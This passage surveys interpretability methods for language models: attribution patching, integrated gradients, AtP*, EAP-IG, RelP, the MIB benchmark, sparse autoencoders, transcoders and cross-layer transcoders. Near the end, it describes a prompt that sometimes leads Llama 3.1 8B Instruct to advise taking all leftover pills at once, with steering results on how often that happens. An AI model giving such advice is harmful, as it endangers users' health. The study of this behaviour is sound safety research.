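Gradient × input violates sensitivity on the flat part of the sigmoid. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT lack implementation invariance because they replace derivatives with finite differences, which do not obey the chain rule. Averaging the gradient along any fixed path satisfies all the properties other than symmetry, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the straight line is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry.

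The sum property follows from the chain rule. Let F(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Its derivative is

F′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating each term on the right gives the attribution of one input. The attributions therefore add up to the change in output.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that any method with both linearity and the sum property can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to small changes to the input. The sum property constrains only the total change between two endpoints. Patching measures the change between two chosen endpoints, so integrated gradients is better suited to estimating the effect of patching than the effect of small changes.

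A corrupted prompt serves as the second endpoint. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, the attributions add up to 6. Tokens that are the same in both prompts get zero. If the prompts differ in only one token, that token gets the whole 6, and the researcher learns nothing new. The method is informative when applied to activations inside the network, because many of them differ between the two runs.

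Using a real prompt as the baseline replaces the concern about an arbitrary baseline with a smaller one about how the model behaves between two ordinary inputs. A point on the path between them, such as a blend of the embeddings of "John" and "Mary", corresponds to no text, and the model was not trained on such blends.

### Components that attribution patching misses

The gradient estimate can fail for attention heads in the same way as in the sigmoid example. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that when only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the dot product of that key and the query. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient with respect to its queries and keys is close to zero, even when the corrupted prompt would move the attention elsewhere.

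Their corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. If A is a head's vector of attention weights at one position, the estimated effect of patching the query there is

(A_patched − A_clean) · ∂m/∂A

In the sigmoid example, the first factor would be the true −0.498. Patching a key changes the weights at every later position, so the method adds up the corresponding terms. Calculating this naively for all keys takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found a way to do it in time proportional to the square. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

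The other cause of missed components is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through its effect on later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component looks ten times less important than it is.

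To prevent this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then combines the L estimates Îₗ:

(1/(L − 1)) · Σₗ |Îₗ|

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The combined score is 1.10/11, or 0.10, so the component is no longer missed. This correction, called GradDrop, needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

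Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were single MLP neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, at each token position. The prompts included an IOI sentence, a question about which country a city is in, and random text. The researchers ranked the components by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat four alternatives that patched components one at a time, in random subsets or in blocks, and AtP\* improved on it. Most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the attention weights.

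GradDrop helped less in averages over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt rarely recurs on others. The evidence that cancellation caused the misses is incomplete. Of the three missed neurons that GradDrop corrected most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect. The tests measured only how well the methods ranked components, not how close the estimates were to the true effects.

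AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also devised a way to bound the effects of those it misses. They patch random subsets of components and, for each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024, at a confidence level such as 99 percent. In one trial, the method found the largest missed component fairly early. In another, there was no large miss, and the bound kept tightening as the number of samples grew. The test assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and that interactions between components are weak.

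### Path averaging for edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied integrated gradients to the connections between components. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), runs the model on blends of the two prompts' embeddings and averages the gradients. With x the clean embeddings, x′ the corrupted ones and n steps, the score of an edge is

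(e_corr − e_clean) · (1/n) Σₖ ∂m/∂v (x′ + (k/n)(x − x′))

where e is the earlier part's contribution and v is the whole input to the later part. Five steps were enough in their tests, so the method takes about five times as long as plain edge attribution patching. The sum samples each part of the path at the end nearest the clean prompt, which is less accurate than using midpoints. In the sigmoid example it would give −0.349. The blended inputs also make it possible to use the KL divergence as the metric, which does not work with plain attribution patching.

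Hanna and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with and without path averaging on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They measured circuit faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on the corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on the clean ones. Path averaging raised faithfulness by about 0.1 for small circuits on the Greater-Than task and by at least 0.2 on a task about capitals and countries. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits that plain edge attribution patching found were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Path averaging did not help on IOI. With the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

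The agreement task shows why overlap with a known circuit can mislead. Plain edge attribution patching scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. Without that edge, clean information does not reach the components that depend on it. A circuit missing one edge can therefore contain every correct component and still fail the task. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from edge attribution patching were not always faithful, despite overlapping heavily with the components of hand-found circuits.

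Overlap is no more reliable for comparing circuits across tasks. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (for example, that diamonds are gems) have a component overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical sets. The category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reaches only 0.2 on the category task.

EAP-IG found better circuits, but its estimates were not better on every measure. Its scores correlated more strongly with the true effects of patching, above 0.8 on every task, and were better at picking out the few dozen most important edges. However, their total error was not consistently smaller, and they ranked the true effects less accurately over all edges. One reason for the mixed result may be that EAP-IG moves the whole input along the path, whereas patching changes one edge. Path averaging corrects for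 flat regions, but it also divides joint effects between the parts involved, as it did with the product x₁x₂.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) analyses a further flaw in EAP-IG. As the input moves along a straight line at constant speed, activations inside the network change unevenly, but EAP-IG multiplies each activation's total change by its average gradient, as if the activation changed evenly. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, two activations are a = x² and b = x, and the metric is a² + 0.8b. Patching a changes the metric by 1, and patching b changes it by 0.8. EAP-IG gives a a score of ⅔, the average of its gradient 2x² along the path, and b a score of 0.8, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

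The remedy is conductance, which weights the gradient at each step by the distance the activation moves during that step:

Σₖ ∂m/∂a (xᵏ) · (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ)

As the steps become small, this gives 1 for a and 0.8 for b. Wu and colleagues prove that when the metric is a sum of separate branches, conductance always gets the order right, but EAP-IG's formula can get it wrong. In their tests, the circuits were about as faithful as before. Arora and colleagues likewise call conductance the correct form for internal activations, but find that the two formulas strongly agree in practice.

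### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) corrects the estimate with less compute. It keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Nanda is a co-author of both *RelP* and *AtP*.

Relevance patching (RelP) treats the rescaling factor in each normalization step as a constant, as Nanda had already recommended. It also changes the backward pass through the smooth nonlinear function in MLP layers. In GPT-2, this function is the GELU, which multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. RelP holds Φ(z) constant, so the slope becomes Φ(z), the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (z, GELU(z)).

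At z = −0.75, near the bottom of its dip, the GELU has a gradient of about 0.001 and a value of −0.170. The gradient predicts that patching z to zero will raise the output by less than 0.001. RelP uses a slope of 0.227 and predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.170, which is the exact change. For a patch to z = 1, the true change is 1.01. RelP predicts 0.40, which is too low but much closer than the gradient's 0.001.

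The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the effects of real activation patching on 100 IOI prompts. In each cell, attribution patching comes first and RelP second.

| | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
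| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP was better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models, and the difference in the other was small. Its results were much weaker on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, so the rules may not work as well on larger models. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

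RelP is one of the modified backward rules, most of which failed the randomization tests. But for linear layers, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a rule that keeps negative contributions, and Sixt and colleagues had found that this kind of rule does not converge to a fixed pattern. The comparison with activation patching also tests accuracy more directly than randomization does. However, RelP is not implementation invariant, because its result depends on which factor of a product the researcher holds constant, and that choice must suit each architecture.

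### Scores on a common benchmark

Most of these papers used their own tasks and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests circuits on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, using four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each method ranks a model's edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

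f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with every edge ablated. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1 across all sizes, so a perfect copy of the model scores 0. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, so circuits that strengthen the right answer score higher.

The table shows distances for some of the tasks. Unless a row states otherwise, the ranking used activations from the corrupted prompt.

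| | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | IOI, Gemma 2 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching with average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
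| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average, but its lead over plain edge attribution patching is slight when measured by distance. Across the eleven combinations of task and model they report, EAP-IG was better in four, equal in four and worse in three. Without the result for IOI in Qwen 2.5, plain edge attribution patching would have the lower average distance. The version of EAP-IG that blends activations separately at each layer is competitive but takes longer, because its running time also grows with the number of layers.

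Exact activation patching was best on GPT-2 Small but far worse than both gradient methods on Qwen 2.5. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues had only enough compute to run it on a few examples. Patching also scores each edge with the others intact, whereas a circuit test ablates thousands of edges together. Even a perfect estimate of single patches would have this limitation, so a method that estimates them more accurately will not necessarily find better circuits.

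Two later developments address this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, found that combining several methods, and filtering out components with unstable contributions, worked particularly well. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues published Matryoshka attribution, which learns the ranking directly. It gives every part of the network a score, initially zero, and repeats these steps:

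1. Choose a random number k of parts to keep, and a pair of prompts.
2. Turn each score s into a mask value σ(s + c), with c chosen so that the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, replacing each part's activation with a mixture of its current value and its corrupted value. The mask value is the share of the current value.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

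The method grew out of mask learning, but its first step is a form of integrated gradients. When all scores are equal, every mask value is the same fraction t = k/N, where N is the number of parts, so the whole model is partway between the corrupted and clean runs. Choosing k at random averages the gradient along the path between those runs. Arora and colleagues prove that, under ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores after one step rank the parts by integrated gradients with weight 6t(1 − t), which is largest at the middle of the path. As training continues and the scores separate, the gradients are computed on models whose low-ranked parts are already mostly corrupted. The ranking can therefore reflect joint effects that one-at-a-time scores ignore.

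Matryoshka attribution ranked first on MIB's official leaderboard, averaging 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its margin ranged from 46 to 343 percent, depending on the task and model. The score is the performance ratio, on which circuits that matched the full model at every size would get about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' normalized logit difference averages more than five times the full model's. Such circuits keep the parts that support the answer and corrupt those that oppose it. Their average distance from the model must be at least 4.6, much worse than that of a random ranking, so they show what can produce the answer rather than how the model balances the evidence.

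Arora and colleagues recognize two flaws in the performance ratio. Values far above 1 at some circuit sizes can hide poor results at others, and large circuits dominate the area under the curve. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, because the curve rises to 1 as the last half of the edges is restored. They introduced a compactness score, which measures how often a circuit still favors the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component. It could pull ahead by sampling small circuits more often, but with some loss in the performance ratio. Its large lead on the leaderboard therefore overstates its advantage over gradients for finding small circuits.

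### How much the circuit depends on the experiment

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. MIB's results support this. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, ranking edges by the effect of substituting average activations instead of corrupted ones raised the distance from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected a difference, because they tested all the circuits with corrupted activations. A circuit does best under the kind of ablation used to select it, so a score means little if the kind of ablation isn't reported.

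The circuit found also depends on which prompts are used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. For each task they drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and found a circuit for each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.561, equivalent to two circuits of 100 edges each sharing about 72. The index was 0.790 with new datasets from the same generator and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, or about 89 shared edges out of 100.

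Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 Small and found that an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With the gradient estimate, the variation often exceeded the average. Averaging over more prompts reduces the uncertainty in both cases, but the gradient estimate requires more prompts.

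Different settings can also produce different circuits that work about equally well. On the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges with only 3 in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20 and 19 percent of the prompts, so faithfulness is no basis for choosing one over the other as the model's mechanism.

When Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task in four models, the circuits found with conductance overlapped across sets at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. But the circuits still depended on wording. When they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Méloux and colleagues found that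 circuits changed little under paraphrasing, but they had not paraphrased the agreement task and had averaged the scores over whole datasets. An average over several templates can be stable and still combine mechanisms that the model never uses together on one prompt.

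## Attribution between learned features

An attribution can be correct and still explain nothing if the part it scores has no clear meaning. The brightness of a single pixel means little without its neighbours, and an attention head or MLP layer usually does many jobs at once. Neurons are much smaller, but many also respond to unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier of biographies and found an influential neuron that was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on text with capital letters or numbers. They knew how much it affected the output, but not whether it helped the classifier recognise a person's profession or gender.

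### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A network can do this if only a few features are present at once. For example, the single number h = a − b can store two non-negative features, a and b. When only one is present, ReLU(h) recovers a and ReLU(−h) recovers b. If both equal 1, h is 0 and both seem absent. This error, called interference, is rare when the features are rare.

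Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two properties have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the directions are perpendicular, so they do not interfere, but each of the two neurons responds to both properties. With or without superposition, a direction that combines several neurons may have a clearer meaning than any one of them.

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from a model's activations x:

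f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

The first line computes the activations f of a large number of features. The second adds up the features' directions (the columns of W_D), each weighted by its activation. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of f, which keeps most features at zero on any one input. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the model itself uses these directions, and Shi and colleagues cite evidence that nearly random directions score almost as well on several common tests.

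### Scoring thousands of features

Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. They then rewrote each activation as an exact sum:

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the error term ε is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, between 1 and 15 percent of the variance. The sum equals x, so the model's output stays the same, but the features are now part of the computation and have derivatives. By the chain rule, the derivative of the metric m with respect to fᵢ is vᵢ · ∂m/∂x. Attribution patching therefore scores every feature with a single backward pass:

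(fᵢ,patch − fᵢ,clean) · (vᵢ · ∂m/∂x)

If the gradient is (1, 2) and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 2.2. A patch that lowers the feature's activation from 3 to 1 then has an estimated effect of −4.4.

The estimates agreed well with real patches except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where they were too small. Nanda had found similar estimates for larger components to be inaccurate in the same places. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps, which was more accurate there, and the model was small enough to make the extra computation practical.

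They tested the method on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes, counting both features and error terms, accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The comparison favours features somewhat, because an error term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely reduced the circuits' faithfulness.

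To get a circuit they could interpret, Marks and colleagues kept only the 86 nodes with the largest effects. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect the start of the relative clause, and others promote the matching verb form. The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

Raters found the features easier to interpret than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave randomly chosen features an average interpretability score of 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. Features from the agreement circuit averaged 62.3. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

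### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to change what a classifier relied on. They trained the classifier on top of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, so the labels didn't show that the classifier was meant to use profession.

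The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. The researchers read the passages on which each feature was most active and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They set these 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often its output matched the person's profession, how often it matched their gender, and its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. A classifier that ignores gender should match it about 50 percent of the time.

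| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the same biographies | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on all four groups | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they could not repeat the procedure with them. They instead chose the 55 neurons in the table using labelled biographies from all four groups, which were not available to the feature method, and the result was still much worse than with features.

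In the 2022 planted-cue study, saliency maps did not help users find cues they did not already suspect. A list of readable features could solve that problem, because an unwanted cue would appear on it without anyone having to name it first. The experiment by Marks and colleagues does not fully test this, because they chose the data for its gender cue and knew what to look for.

### A fixed weight between two features

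When an MLP layer lies between two features, the gradient from one to the other describes their connection only for the current input. Suppose a later feature receives the output of a single neuron, ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the activations of two earlier features. If p is 0.5 and q is 1, the slope with respect to p is 1. If p stays at 0.5 but q is 0, the slope is 0. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who finds that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt. The researcher still does not know whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do.

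Dunefsky and colleagues addressed this with transcoders, as did Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimizes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Because the residual stream is a sum, feature i contributes the following to the input of feature j in a later layer:

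zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

This is gradient × activation again, but the gradient dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every prompt. If dᵢ is (2, 1) and eⱼ is (1, 0.5), the gradient is 2.5, so the contribution is 10 when zᵢ is 4 and 0 when zᵢ is 0.

The formula covers only the direct path between two features. Effects that pass through an MLP layer in between go through that layer's own transcoder features. Normalization also rescales the weight by a factor that varies from prompt to prompt. For paths through attention heads, both groups hold the attention pattern fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues do not explain how the pattern arises, but Ge and colleagues address this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

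A transcoder still contains a ReLU, like the small MLP in the example, but Ge and colleagues argue that the nonlinearity is now inside units that people can interpret. If the feature that contributes most to a later feature is active on a new input, they expect the later feature to be active again, unless other features with negative weights counteract it.

However, a transcoder only approximates the MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced MLP layers with transcoders in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, this worsened the models' predictions no more than sparse autoencoders did, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders only. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

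### Identifying a feature without reading the text

To test whether circuits reveal what a feature does, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to interpret randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small without seeing any text that activated the features. They could look at activations, attributions and fixed weights, but could refer to tokens only by their position. This rule guards against confirmation bias, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned about in the use of saliency maps.

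One of these features, number 355 in the transcoder for layer 8, was strongly active on token 37 of a certain passage. The researchers traced its largest contributions back to features in the first layer. They then multiplied the encoder vectors of those features by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows the tokens that activate each feature most. The results were:

- At token 37, the contributing features responded to semicolons.
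- At token 36, one responded to years such as 1973 and 1967.
- At token 35, a feature in a middle layer had strong fixed weights from two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames.
- At token 31, one responded to an opening parenthesis.

They concluded that feature 355 detects semicolons inside citations. They then looked at the text, which contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and found that other passages that strongly activated the feature were similar. The test was only partly blind, because first-layer features often respond to a single token and so nearly reveal the text. In most of their other case studies, the researchers therefore also did not allow themselves to see which first-layer features were active.

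Features can also separate mechanisms that look identical at the level of attention heads. Ge and colleagues compared two versions of the indirect object task, one beginning "When John and Mary went to the store" and the other "When Mary and John went to the store". Both continue "John gave the bag to", and GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "Mary" for both, using the same heads but completely different features. In the first version, the model finds Mary through a feature for a name that follows "and", and in the second, through a feature for the person or thing the text is mainly about. This comparison uses one pair of sentences, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not generalize to other inputs.

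### The case for neurons

Learned features take a lot of computing power to train and leave some reconstruction error, so they need to be clearly better than neurons to be worth using. The evidence from the first transcoder circuits was mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues studied an important MLP layer in the Greater-Than task, keeping only the transcoder features or the neurons that varied most. Recovering most of the performance took only a handful of features but many more neurons. But adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

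Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the comparison by Marks and colleagues used the wrong neurons. In that comparison, each MLP "neuron" was a number in the layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed its inputs together. Those inputs, the MLP activations, are better candidates for meaningful units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs.

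Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with RelP, which achieved nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons.

Their version of RelP includes a correction for Llama's MLP layers, which multiply two functions of the input. Once RelP holds the nonlinear part constant, both functions are linear, and gradient × input counts their product twice, as it does for x₁x₂. The correction halves the gradient, which removes the double counting and restores the sum property.

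To see whether the neurons were also meaningful, Arora and colleagues traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had already studied this question with cross-layer transcoders, a later kind of transcoder. Arora and colleagues used attribution scores to pick out 257 neurons, then selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen factor, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, steering a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

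These results greatly weaken the argument that features are needed to keep circuits small. They do not show that neurons are as easy to understand as features, since the 23 neurons in the readable account are fewer than a tenth of those the method found. People gave neurons low ratings in the earlier study, but that does not settle the question because the neurons they rated did not include MLP activations. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret.

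### Describing groups of neurons

The same researchers tried to solve that problem by automating the grouping and labelling. Their system, presented in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes each neuron by two lists of attributions. The input list gives each earlier token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the output list gives the neuron's contribution to each of the model's top five logits.

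The system treats two neurons as similar only if both lists are similar. It computes the cosine similarity of the input lists, a, and of the output lists, b, sets negative values to zero, and combines the two using their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions score zero. The system averages the scores over many prompts and sorts the neurons into a chosen number of groups.

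Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs, and other language models try to predict the attributions from the descriptions alone. For the groups in the Dallas example, predictions from the models' descriptions of inputs had an average correlation of 0.77 with the actual attributions, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's descriptions. For outputs, the average correlation was 0.81 for the models' descriptions and 0.65 for the expert's. The models had an advantage, because their figures are for the best of 20 attempts.

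A description may predict attributions well and still be wrong about what a group does, so Arora and colleagues also steered the groups. On the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Setting a group described as "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent. Removing a "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Removing most of the other groups had little effect.

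The researchers then examined a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, is in a hurry and has five pills left over. The model may recommend taking all of them at once. Without steering, 28 percent of 50 responses were harmful. The table shows how this rate changed when the researchers removed a group or doubled its activations. It also gives the correlation, across 150 variants of the prompt, between a group's attribution and the rate of harmful answers.

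| Automatic label | Neurons | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful when removed (%) | Harmful when doubled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88 | 20 |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12 | 90 |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0 | 52 |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0 | 38 |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | +0.24 | 56 | 38 |

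Changing the first two groups had the effects their correlations suggest. Removing the "pills safety redirect" group, which responds to the word "pills", made harmful answers much more common, although 21 percent of the responses were incoherent. Doubling the group that responds to "ridiculous" had a similar effect.

For the other three groups, removal changed the rate of harmful answers in the opposite direction from what the correlation suggests. Two of their labels are also misleading, since removing the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated harmful answers and removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled their rate. Arora and colleagues suggest that the "urgent medication reminders" group is involved in following instructions generally, which its label does not convey. The gradients identified groups of neurons with large effects on the answer, but steering was needed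 to determine the direction of those effects.

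## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph traces how a language model computes the next token for one prompt. Most of its nodes are active features, and its edges are the linear effects of one node on another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) by extending the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a new kind of transcoder, corrects the result so that it matches the original model on the chosen prompt, and computes the edges with gradients.

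### The cross-layer transcoder

The transcoders of 2024 each reproduced a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

The rows of E_ℓ are the features' encoder vectors. JumpReLU returns its input if it is above a learned threshold and zero otherwise. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output y_ℓ adds up contributions from the features in that layer and all earlier ones:

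ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

A feature therefore has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. In a model with 18 MLP layers, a feature in layer 5 has 14 decoder vectors. Training minimizes

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where i runs over the features of all layers, Dᵢ joins feature i's decoder vectors into one long vector, and the researcher sets λ and c. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty for a very active feature is hardly larger than for a moderately active one. It therefore mainly limits how many features are active. The factor ‖Dᵢ‖ prevents training from evading the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors.

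Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest CLTs had an average of 88 active features per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

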